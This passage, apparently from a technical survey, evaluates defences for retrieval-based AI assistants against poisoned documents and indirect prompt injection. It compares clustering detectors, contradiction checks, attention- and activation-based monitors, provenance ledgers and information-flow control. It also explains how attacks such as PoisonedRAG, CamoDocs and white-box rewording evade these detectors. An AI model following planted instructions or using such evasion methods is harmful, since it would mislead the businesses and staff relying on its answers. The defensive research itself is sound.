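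The original log entries still contained the correct address. A safer design would have ordinary software copy addresses and times from their fixed fields, and have the model write only the commentary. That separation would matter if the manufacturer investigated version B, because its logs would include file names and email subjects that the supplier had written.

### Why a plain false statement passes

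The false payment rule in version A appears on page nine in ordinary type. The parser and OCR produce the same words, so PhantomLint finds no mismatch. The sentence contains no instruction for PromptGuard to detect, and DataSentinel's test model can still repeat the key after reading it. A general model would be correct to answer no if asked whether the document contains injected instructions.

Better training can't remove this limit. Suppose two manufacturers receive the same document from a supplier, saying that the second approval has been waived, and only one of them has actually waived it. A detector that reads only the document has no basis for giving the two companies different verdicts, so it must be wrong about one of them. The information needed to tell them apart is in each manufacturer's own payment policy.

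False statements are easier to catch when they contradict common knowledge or another page of the same document, because a general model may notice the contradiction. The model could also flag approval rules in a supplier's document, and so could a phrase rule for the supplier folder. But a flag wouldn't show that the approval rule was false, and a supplier might quote a real one for good reasons.

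Hiding the false rule would increase the supplier's risk of being caught, because a tool that compared the whole page with the extracted text could report the mismatch, even though the sentence contains no instruction. If the rule is in plain view, there is no mismatch to report, and the only risk to the supplier is an employee who reads page nine and knows the policy.

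## Comparing documents with one another

Comparing the supplier's document with others can provide evidence that its own text lacks. An attacker who plants several texts to influence the answer to one question tends to make them similar, so they may stand out as a group. A false statement may also contradict a true one elsewhere in the collection.

### Finding groups of similar documents

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks a whole knowledge base before anyone asks a question. It is based on the observation that the five texts the PoisonedRAG attack plants for one question have very similar embeddings, while the embeddings of harmless documents are more spread out. This similarity is expected in the black-box version of the attack, which copies the question into all five texts.

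CleanBase first computes an embedding for every document, then links two documents if either is among the other's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Even a document that resembles nothing else gets links, so at this stage a link is only weak evidence that two documents are similar.

It then removes the weaker links. From a random half of them, it calculates the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, and sets a threshold:

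τ = μ + zσ

The default value of z is 2.5, and only links with a similarity above τ remain. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, about 1 link in 160 would remain.

Finally, CleanBase searches for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents all linked to one another, and flags every document in them. Suppose the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.06, so the threshold is 0.85. Three planted texts with pairwise similarities of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88 form a clique. If the last similarity were 0.84, two of the texts would no longer be linked, and CleanBase would flag none of the three unless they belonged to other cliques.

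The results depend heavily on the settings. Without the threshold, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of harmless documents. When Jin and colleagues replaced their usual embedding model with ANCE, another common one, CleanBase missed 92.6% of PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, up from 9.6%. A company would need to plant test documents in its own collection to find out whether its settings work.

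Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits on both error rates, but their proofs treat the similarities between documents as independent random draws. In a real collection, documents on the same subject resemble one another in groups, which is what causes false alarms. The measured rates are therefore a better guide than these limits.

### Results on six collections

The tests covered nine attacks and six collections, which ranged from 5,183 scientific documents to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. Five of the attacks plant explicit instructions. The other four are designed for RAG systems: two versions of PoisonedRAG; GASLITEing, which tunes passages to match several questions; and Phantom, which uses trigger phrases. The comparison included PromptGuard, Meta's trained classifier, and DataSentinel, which checks whether a document stops a model from repeating a key. The next table gives averages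 across the collections.

| Measure | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
| Missed, five instruction attacks | 0–2.0% | 0–0.1% | 19.0–69.8% |
| Missed, black-box PoisonedRAG | 5.7% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| Missed, white-box PoisonedRAG | 34.2% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
| Missed, GASLITEing | 0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Missed, Phantom | 16.5% | 29.4% | 99.2% |

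DataSentinel missed nearly all the PoisonedRAG texts because they contain no instruction. CleanBase can catch many of them because it doesn't rely on finding one. It was also the fastest of the three, which matters for a knowledge base that changes every night. It checked 57,638 financial documents in 1 minute, compared with 13 minutes for PromptGuard and more than ten hours for DataSentinel.

CleanBase's results vary widely between collections, which the averages don't show. In the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker knows the retriever's internals and tunes each text separately to match the question, which makes the texts less alike. CleanBase missed 0.2% of these texts on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, but 72.6% on Natural Questions.

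Removing the flagged documents can make an attack much less effective. On HotpotQA, it cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%. Some of the remaining 6% may be ordinary errors, because 4% of answers still matched the attacker's choice when PromptGuard had removed all the poison from the retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, however, CleanBase lowered the white-box attack's success rate only from 91% to 73%.

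### About 100 false alarms for each real one

The Natural Questions collection has 2,681,468 harmless documents, and the attack added 500 poisoned ones, five for each of 100 questions. For black-box PoisonedRAG, CleanBase had a detection rate r of 90.4% and a false positive rate f of 1.8%. The poisoned share p was 500 / 2,681,968, or about 0.0186%. The formula for precision given earlier becomes

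precision = (0.000186 × 0.904) / (0.000186 × 0.904 + 0.999814 × 0.018) ≈ 0.9%

The same calculation for the other detectors gives these results:

| Detector | Poisoned documents found, out of 500 | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 452 | about 48,000 | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard | 481 | about 963,000 | 0.05% |
| DataSentinel | 4 | about 19,000 | 0.02% |

DataSentinel was too slow to run on the whole collection, so its figure for harmless documents is an estimate from a sample of 5,000. Picking documents at random would give a precision of 0.019%. DataSentinel did practically no better here, while CleanBase's precision was about 50 times higher.

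That is a real improvement, but checking every document CleanBase flagged would still take an employee about 800 hours at one minute each. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate.

Small test collections can make a detector look much more precise. On SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, CleanBase found all the black-box PoisonedRAG texts and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. If the attack again added 500 texts, precision was about 99%, but nearly 9% of the collection would have been poisoned, far more than a company would normally expect.

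### When a false alarm costs little

Jin and colleagues accept that CleanBase can flag many harmless documents in a large collection. They argue that deleting those documents does little damage, because other documents usually contain the same information. The share of ordinary questions for which at least one correct document was retrieved fell only from 66.0% to 65.7% on average.

Those questions might not have depended on the deleted documents, so the researchers ran a harder test. They sampled harmless documents flagged by at least one of the three detectors and had a language model write a question about each. After CleanBase ran, the retriever found the original document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8%. The answer score barely fell, from 83.4 to 82.8.

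This test is less demanding than it seems. On Natural Questions, PromptGuard flagged about 20 times as many documents as CleanBase, so most of the sampled documents were probably ones that CleanBase had kept. Wrong answers can also still score well, because the score measures how similar an answer's embedding is to a reference answer's. For example, "a second approval is required" and "no second approval is required" could score as very similar. On HotpotQA, PromptGuard cut the share of questions for which the retriever found the original document from 96.4% to 3.4%, but the answer score fell only from 83.3 to 65.9.

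The argument about redundancy is strongest for collections like Wikipedia, where several pages may mention the same fact. CleanBase also flags a document only if it closely resembles at least two others, so the documents it deletes are more likely than most to have near-copies. However, it deletes the whole group, so if the group consists of ten copies of a policy, the policy is lost unless a document outside the group also contains it.

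Similar documents can also contain different facts. The manufacturer might use one contract template for 300 suppliers, with a different price and delivery date in each copy. The contracts' embeddings could be close enough to form cliques, but each contract may be the only source for its price. The manufacturer would do better to hold flagged documents in such a collection for review than to delete them automatically.

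### Filtering when someone asks a question

A filter can instead compare only the few documents that the system retrieves for a question. If an attacker has targeted that question, poisoned documents make up a much larger share of these few than of the whole collection.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustRAG as removing unusually tight clusters from the retrieved documents, along with documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. ReliabilityRAG has the model answer the question from each document separately, then looks for documents whose answers are inconsistent with the rest. RobustRAG also collects separate answers, but builds the final answer from keywords that enough of them share. It works only if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.

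That condition largely determines how well RobustRAG works. Jung and colleagues planted ten texts per question, enough to break it, and PoisonedRAG succeeded against RobustRAG in about half of their HotpotQA tests. When Bin Munir and colleagues planted five texts per question and retrieved 50 documents, RobustRAG at its best setting cut the attack success rate to 3.3% on HotpotQA and 6.7% on Natural Questions. These figures are rough because they ran a simplified version on only 30 questions per collection.

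ReliabilityRAG did poorly in the one test that Jin and colleagues ran, where it reduced the success rate of a simple instruction attack on Natural Questions only from 95% to 85%. Without a defence, about 95% of the retrieved documents were poisoned, so a method that looks for agreement between documents had few genuine ones to compare.

Generating separate answers also takes time. In tests by Jin and colleagues, an ordinary system took 8.4 seconds per question, TrustRAG 19.9 seconds and ReliabilityRAG 162.9 seconds. Users face this delay with every question, whereas CleanBase runs in advance.

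TrustRAG was about as effective as CleanBase in those tests, with an average attack success rate of around 9%, but it also removed more useful evidence. Jung and colleagues measured the effect on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't already know. Without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the model's 3.3% with no documents. Accuracy stayed at or below 12.6% at every threshold they tried.

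On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions from memory, so losing evidence reduced accuracy less than it otherwise would have. The manufacturer's files are more like NeoQA in this respect, because a general language model has never seen the company's payment policy. A filter that looks harmless on questions about famous people could therefore make the assistant nearly useless for questions about the company's own files.

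Comparing retrieved documents may also contribute less than simpler checks. The filter by Bin Munir and colleagues sorts the documents into three clusters and keeps the largest. On the Natural Questions dataset, clustering alone cut the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 33%. A separate check for text that copies the question cut it to 4%, though an attacker can avoid that check by rewording the question. Clustering also needs enough documents to compare. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the filter.

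### Poison that doesn't form a group

An attacker can avoid CleanBase by planting only one or two documents per question, because a clique needs at least three. Jin and colleagues confirmed that CleanBase gave no protection in this case, but they argue that planting so few documents makes the attack less effective. On the collection of financial documents, cutting the number of texts from five to two lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29%, with no defence in place.

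They also tested attackers who kept all five texts but made them less alike. The black-box attacker reworded the texts, while the white-box attacker knew which embedding model CleanBase used and adjusted the texts to avoid a match. The table gives averages across the six collections.

| Measure | Black-box attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds, no detector | 52.7% | 48.8% |
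| Altered attack succeeds, no detector | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Altered attack succeeds, with CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Altered texts that CleanBase misses | 20.3% | 96.1% |

Jin and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for the black-box attacker. But against the white-box attacker, CleanBase caught almost nothing, and its removals lowered the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The rest of the drop came from changes that an attacker would make only to evade the detector. A defender could keep the choice of embedding model secret, but the poor result with ANCE suggests that few models may work well enough to choose from.

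Newer attacks often succeed with a single document. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested texts that present a false answer as a recent correction of the accepted one. With one text per question, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the collection and the answering model. This weakens the argument that using fewer documents makes an attack much less effective.

However, the set-up made success easier because the planted texts had little competition. Lu and colleagues indexed 100 of them alongside only 115 to 127 genuine passages from Natural Questions and 200 from HotpotQA. Success rates were lowest, at 61% to 63%, on MS-MARCO, where they indexed 9,139 genuine passages. They tested no detectors, but CleanBase could flag one of these texts only if it happened to resemble at least two other documents.

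In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) removed another of the attacker's advantages by writing each poisoned document without knowing what users would ask. They used longer documents on medicine, finance and world events, and planted one at a time. The system retrieved the medical poison for 76% of questions, and 78% of those answers contained the false claim, so about 59% of all attempts succeeded. When the system retrieved 20 documents instead of 5, the success rate was still about 60%, because the additional genuine text made the poison less persuasive but the system also retrieved the poison more often.

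GPT-4o mini detected only 2.6% of the MIRAGE documents. A test of perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's wording, couldn't separate them from harmless text either. Both methods examine documents one at a time. The main experiments didn't test any detector that compares documents, but CleanBase would find no clique if only one text were planted.

CamoDocs, the attack by Jung and colleagues, uses several documents but spreads out their embeddings. It also mixes false claims with harmless text and avoids copying the question. On HotpotQA, it succeeded against TrustRAG in 23% to 29% of tests with three open models, compared with about 8% for PoisonedRAG. Without the step that spreads out the embeddings, the success rate with one of those models was 11.5%, which suggests that TrustRAG relies on the clusters.

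CamoDocs did less well elsewhere, with success rates of 9% to 11% against TrustRAG on Natural Questions. Its texts also contain out-of-place words that a reader would probably notice. Jung and colleagues didn't test CleanBase, but it looks for the kind of similarity their attack is designed to remove.

### Checking whether sources contradict each other

A contradiction check can detect a single poisoned document if the collection also contains a genuine document on the same point. It usually uses natural language inference, in which a model reads two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

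*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for contradictions between retrieved documents and between the two halves of each document. It also checks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting and documents whose embeddings are far from the rest. Another component checks whether the documents support the model's answer. The system combines all these results into a trust score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score is below 0.5.

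They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and on 40 rules for writing secure software. The next table gives the share of poisoned cases it detected.

| Change to the document | TruthfulQA, 15 poisoned cases | Secure-coding rules, 12 poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Added contradictory statement | 53% | 0% |
| Added misleading qualification | 20% | 0% |
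| Swapped name or value | 0% | 58% |

With so few cases, one more detection would raise a result by seven or eight percentage points. The results may also understate the detector's ability, because a case counted as missed even if the system never retrieved the poisoned document. Still, the detector was reliable only for added instructions, which phrase rules and classifiers can also find.

The detector caught 58% of the poisoned cases with swapped values. Giri and colleagues suggest that a changed identifier or number in a technical rule creates inconsistencies with other rules. But the published precision was only 29%, which means that the detector flagged 17 of the 68 clean cases along with 7 of the 12 poisoned ones. Some of those 17 may have involved a poisoned rule that the system retrieved for another question. Even so, a company that had to investigate a quarter of its clean cases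 would soon stop using the detector.

Giri and colleagues found that the inference model gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 both to texts that conflicted and to texts on unrelated subjects. A retriever often returns documents that are only loosely related, so a high score may just mean that two documents discuss different things. A more capable language model might make fewer such errors, but Giri and colleagues didn't test one as the checker.

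A filter can also compare each document with the answer a language model gives without any documents. The filter by Bin Munir and colleagues does this in an optional third stage, which drops documents that clearly contradict the model's answer. When the attacker had reworded the copied question to avoid the earlier check, this stage cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

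This stage can't check facts missing from the model's training data. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the stage made no judgement and kept every document. That is safer than TrustRAG's behaviour on NeoQA, but it means the stage would not check the manufacturer's private payment rules.

A small change inside a genuine document is even harder to detect. Suppose someone with permission to edit the manufacturer's payment policy raises the limit for a second approval from €5,000 to €50,000. The policy's embedding and neighbours barely change, and the edit adds no document that could form a new group. A contradiction check could catch the edit only if another document gave the old limit and the system compared the two.

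Such a check would work better on the supplier's false payment rule in version A, because that rule conflicts with the manufacturer's own policy. The manufacturer could compare each new statement about approvals in the supplier folder with the finance department's documents, instead of waiting for a clerk's question to retrieve both. But companies do make exceptions for particular suppliers, and a genuine exception would also contradict the general policy, so someone in the finance department would still have to decide whether the statement is genuine.

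## Detecting poison from the model's internal activity

A poisoned document can look ordinary and contradict nothing else in the collection, but it can only do harm by influencing the model. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads weight the earlier tokens by how much each should influence the current one. Activations are the numbers each layer calculates for each token. Several detectors look for signs of poison in attention or activations, either before or while the model answers.

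### Attention collapse

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama 3.1 8B five retrieved documents per question, either all clean or with two replaced by PoisonedRAG texts. The model spread its attention fairly evenly over clean documents, but planted ones drew a disproportionate share, which the researchers call attention collapse.

The model also gave the tokens of poisoned answers a higher average probability, and those answers varied less when it was given the same question ten times. A detector that treats uncertainty as a warning sign would therefore tend to rate the attacker's answer as safer than a genuine one.

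The researchers' detector, D-SCAN, measures how much attention each document receives while the model writes its answer:

density of a document = attention from all answer tokens to the document / number of tokens in the document

Dividing by length keeps long documents from scoring high merely because they are long. D-SCAN then converts the densities into shares w that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

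H = −Σ w ln w

Entropy is highest when all documents have equal shares and falls as attention concentrates. For five documents, the maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. The table uses invented shares for the accounts clerk's question.

| Retrieved passages | Shares of attention | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five clean | 22%, 21%, 20%, 19%, 18% | 1.61 |
| One poisoned | 72%, 7%, 7%, 7%, 7% | 0.98 |
| Two poisoned | 40%, 40%, 7%, 7%, 6% | 1.27 |
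| Five poisoned | 20% each | 1.61 |

The last row matches the original PoisonedRAG set-up, in which the attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved. If the planted texts share the attention equally, document entropy can't distinguish them from five clean texts.

D-SCAN combines entropy with other measures of how attention spreads over documents and individual tokens. A linear classifier detects poisoning by comparing a weighted sum of these measures with a threshold. It needs labelled clean and poisoned examples for training. Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They compared it with RevPRAG, which uses activations, with two detectors of made-up answers (ReDeEP and HaloScope), and with general models that they asked for a verdict. The table gives AUROC.

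| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked directly | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With one answer per question, as in normal use, D-SCAN was only slightly better than asking a small model. But asking a model is unreliable, because three other models, including two larger ones from the same family, did much worse.

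The paper doesn't report false positive or false negative rates, but its F1 scores constrain them. Half the test cases were poisoned, so F1 equals 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. On HotpotQA, F1 was 0.78, so D-SCAN must have flagged about 26% of the clean cases if it caught 80% of the attacks, and about 41% if it caught 90%. On 2Wiki, F1 was 0.86, so it must have flagged about 7% of the clean cases if it caught 80% of the attacks, and about 20% if it caught 90%. These false positive rates would be too high for an assistant that people use all day.

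D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, although it did better on successful ones. It could therefore alert an operator to a planted document before anyone received a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues say D-SCAN can also identify which document is responsible, but they don't measure how often it picks the right one.

### When one honest document has the answer

Attention may also concentrate when a single unpoisoned document contains the answer. D-SCAN's tests don't cover this case because their questions needed facts from several documents, so the model's attention would tend to spread out when none of them was poisoned.

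*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the problem in an earlier detector based on the same idea. The paper's AV Filter removes the passage that receives the most attention, and repeats this until attention is spread evenly enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be poisoned. It assumes that most retrieved passages are clean and that at least two support the correct answer. If very few do, those passages may attract high attention, and the filter may remove them.

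The underlying measure distinguished a poisoned set of ten passages from a clean one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of its stronger results, the filter cut the success rate of a planted instruction against Llama 2 from 88% to between 2% and 5% on one question set. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 4% to 6% on average. Attackers can partly evade the filter by optimising their text to attract less attention, but this takes a lot of computation.

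The clerk's question is a hard case for this approach. The supplier's paragraph may be the only passage about approvals for this supplier, so it would probably get most of the model's attention whether it was false or described a real exception. The manufacturer could keep the passage and use the measurement to tell the clerk that the answer depends mainly on a document the supplier wrote, which would be useful whether or not the passage is true.

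### RevPRAG and the activations behind an answer

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for poisoned answers that uses the model's activations at the last input token in every layer, just before the model starts to answer. A neural network converts these activations into a shorter list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for two poisoned answers or two correct ones, and different lists for a poisoned answer and a correct one. The detector then gives a new answer the label of the closest of 100 stored examples.

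Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using three question sets. It caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of five retrieved texts was poisoned. The researchers suggest collecting new training examples for new kinds of attack.

Those results are from 2024, and the later test was much less favourable. On HotpotQA, RevPRAG originally caught 97% of poisoned answers from Llama 3 8B with a false positive rate of 1.7%. When Ren and colleagues tested it on the same question set with Llama 3.1 8B, they measured an AUROC of only 0.71. They don't explain the difference, but as a rival team they may have put less effort into tuning the detector. Another possible reason is that Tan and colleagues used only attacks that had produced the attacker's answer, while Ren and colleagues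 included failed attacks.

The original false positive rate also covers only correct answers. In daily use, a model sometimes gives wrong answers from clean documents, and RevPRAG might mistake some of these errors for poisoning. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, an assistant that answered 2,000 questions a day would raise about 20 false alarms daily.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes dedicated detection of RAG poisoning as relatively underexplored. Its method traces the words that drive an answer back to the retrieved documents.

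### Drift away from the user's task

An injected instruction, as in version B, competes with the user's request. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker to detect the resulting change in the model's activations:

change = activations after reading the document − activations after reading only the user's request

A linear classifier judges whether the change in the model's internal activity suggests that a new task has arrived. Its training data contained harmless instructions added to ordinary paragraphs and no real attacks, but its AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models when the test included malicious instructions. It could also distinguish a question addressed to the model from the same question occurring naturally in the text, but only when it used the later layers.

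On a more varied private collection of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, several languages and subtle injections, AUROC fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. A commercial text classifier from Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, scored 0.959 on this collection.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) measures attention from the last input token to the user's instruction. In certain heads, this attention drops when the accompanying text contains an injection. To find those heads, the researchers compared 30 random sentences with copies that ended in a basic injection. This selected only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B. The detector averages their attention to the instruction and flags an injection when the average is low. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts.

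This advantage largely disappeared when an agent had to read long tool outputs. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, confirmed the good result on short prompts but found an average AUROC of 0.57 on the AgentDojo benchmark. In one model, 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of the shift Attention Tracker relies on. A new version that used all the heads, whether their attention to the instruction rose or fell, reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. These figures are rough because the AgentDojo sample had just 51 cases.

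Later work has also tried to locate the injection. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that classifies each input token separately, using the attention that token receives from the first few tokens of the response.

### Whether the results carry over

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with more training data. They trained linear probes (linear classifiers applied to activations) on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. In AgentDojo settings where the attack, the application and the agent's standing instructions were all new to the probe, AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are slightly inflated because they used the test results to choose the best layer in each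 model.

The probes could detect injected instructions even when the model went on to follow them. Dong and colleagues therefore added a short warning to the model's reasoning when a probe detected an injection. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5 27B from 34.6% to zero.

However, a probe can reach a high AUROC on AgentDojo without learning to recognise injections. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, without any activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test. The benchmark inserts injections at predictable points, and they make the tool output longer. Testing on new attacks doesn't reveal that a probe relies on these cues if the new attacks appear at similar points.

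Kale and Vishwanath then tested probes on harmless cases that matched the attacks more closely. They also retrained probes with such cases among the harmless examples. The table shows the median share of items flagged at the default threshold across six open models.

| Item | Known applications, standard | Known applications, retrained | New applications, standard | New applications, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
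| Same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Retraining the probe on better examples removed most of the false alarms, but it also made the probe miss many more plain-text attacks in new applications. Even in applications it was trained on, the probe flagged a third of harmless instructions meant for human readers, which are common in supplier documents.

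### Cost per question and access to the model

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already calculated. RevPRAG's classifier added about 0.002 seconds per answer. False alarms can add more computing time than the probe if each one triggers a slower check by another model. For a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacked, Kale and Vishwanath estimated that the standard probe would require 315,000 such checks and the retrained one 74,000, at the default threshold in known applications.

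Reading attention can take more memory than reading activations, because fast software for running models normally doesn't keep the full table of attention weights. In tests by Kawasaki and Lee, keeping it raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens, compared with 2.2 GB for a classifier that used activations. The table grows with the square of the input length, so the supplier's whole document, at roughly 8,000 tokens, could require more than 100 GB. Attention Tracker needs only one row of each table, so better software could avoid most of this memory use. D-SCAN's best results require the model to write ten answers to each question, which adds computation.

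Customers of closed models usually can't run these detectors themselves, because the provider returns text but doesn't share the attention weights or activations. The provider can monitor them on customers' behalf, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. But customers can get a different threshold, or a probe trained on their own documents, only if the provider offers one.

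One workaround is to monitor a small open model as it reads the same material. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3 8B read conversations generated by other models, and a probe on Qwen did about as well as probes on the models themselves. *Grounding Probes* (2026) proposes a similar observer for detecting made-up answers, because a probe normally works only on the model that supplied its training data.

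Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral 7B in this way to protect GPT-4o. On a set of questions about recent news, their filter cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 27% to between 9% and 11%. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 70% to about 62%. The customer also has to run a second model for every question, and the filter might miss a text that misleads GPT-4o without affecting Mistral.

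## Tracking sources and linking them to later actions

When a supplier uploads a file, the manufacturer knows who supplied it. A pipeline that keeps only text and embeddings discards this information, and neither the wording of a passage nor its effect on a model shows where it came from. If the pipeline keeps a record of the source, the manufacturer can stop the assistant from acting on an outsider's text and can trace a wrong answer to the document that caused it.

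### What to record about each document

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from, who could change it and when it changed. In 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* jointly with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends logging the path that data follows through an AI system and recording changes in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

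Much of the guidance concerns training data, but the same kind of record suits a knowledge base that changes every night. For the supplier's document, it might look like this:

| What to store | Entry for the supplier's document | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Supplier folder on the shared drive | Deciding how far to trust the text |
| Author | The supplier's account | Finding everything else from that account |
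| Times | Upload, indexing and each later change | Finding answers given since the text arrived |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the file | Detecting changes |
| Trust level | Outside party | Limiting what the assistant does with the text |

The pipeline should take these entries from the drive's own records. The author field inside a Word file contains whatever the supplier typed there.

A single trust level is too crude. The supplier is probably the best source for its own delivery times, but it has no authority over the manufacturer's approval rules. The manufacturer could therefore accept statements about approvals only from the finance department's folder. This would keep version A out of the answers, as long as the system recognised which passages were about approvals.

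### Keeping the record attached to the text

A pipeline can easily lose the record. Splitting turns the twelve-page document into dozens of passages, and each one needs a copy of the record or a link to it. An embedding doesn't reliably show who wrote the text, so the index has to store the record alongside the embedding. The reranker and the program that assembles the model's input must pass on each passage's identifier with its text. If any step returns only the text, later steps can't distinguish the supplier's statements from the finance department's.

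The hash of a file doesn't match the hash of a passage cut from it, and a new version of the parser may extract slightly different text from an unchanged file. The pipeline can store both hashes and the parser's version number, so that an investigator can repeat the extraction and check the passage. NSA advises storing a lasting change to a data element as a new entry that documents the change. For the shared drive, this would mean keeping the old version when a supplier uploads a replacement.

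A claim can also lose its link to its source when the assistant summarizes the supplier's document or saves a note about its payment terms. Unless the system copies the supplier's source record to the new text, the company may trust the false rule as if it came from its own assistant. NSA similarly recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same security classification as its input.

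Attackers also can't easily use a document's text to forge a source record stored outside it. A passage made to look like a separate document, as in MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, may still fool the model, but the operator's log will list one file from one account.

### What a signature proves

The author's software computes a digital signature from the document's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the text has changed since it was signed, so a valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text.

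Both versions of the supplier's document would pass a signature check. The supplier wrote the file and nobody has altered it since, so the signature is valid whether or not the payment rule is true. The NSA gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records attached to media files. They provide context about a file's origin and editing but don't establish that its content is "true". Someone who has stolen the supplier's key can also produce valid signatures.

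Signatures are more useful for the manufacturer's own rules, such as the payment policy that an employee edited in the earlier example to raise the limit for a second approval. NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. If the pipeline accepted only policy files signed by the finance director, it would reject the employee's edit. If it accepted any authorised editor's signature, it would index the new limit, but the ledger would show who had changed it.

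### Rules that follow untrusted text

A trust level has no effect until a rule uses it. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, labels each piece of data and passes the label on to any data derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies the technique to AI agents in a system called FIDES. CaMeL, also from 2025, uses similar ideas but has the agent write its plan as code.

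FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines texts x and y, the labels combine as follows:

- the result is untrusted if x or y is untrusted
- readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

It is hard to tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read, even if most of it had no effect on the output.

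Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the company's rules, which doesn't require recognising an attack. The basic integrity rule allows the agent to take a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only on the basis of trusted data. The confidentiality rule allows it to send data only to people permitted to read that data.

In version B, an accounts clerk might ask the assistant to summarise the supplier's document and email the summary to the purchasing manager. In an ordinary agent, the same model plans the work and reads the document, so everything it writes afterwards is untrusted. If the model follows the hidden instruction and tries to email company data to the outside address, the integrity rule stops the email. The confidentiality rule would stop it too, because the recipient is not authorised to read the data. But the integrity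 rule also stops the summary that the clerk requested, because the model wrote it after reading the document.

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, or planner. It stores the document in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner calls a second, isolated model to summarise the contents, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planner then issues a request to email the purchasing manager, with that variable as the message.

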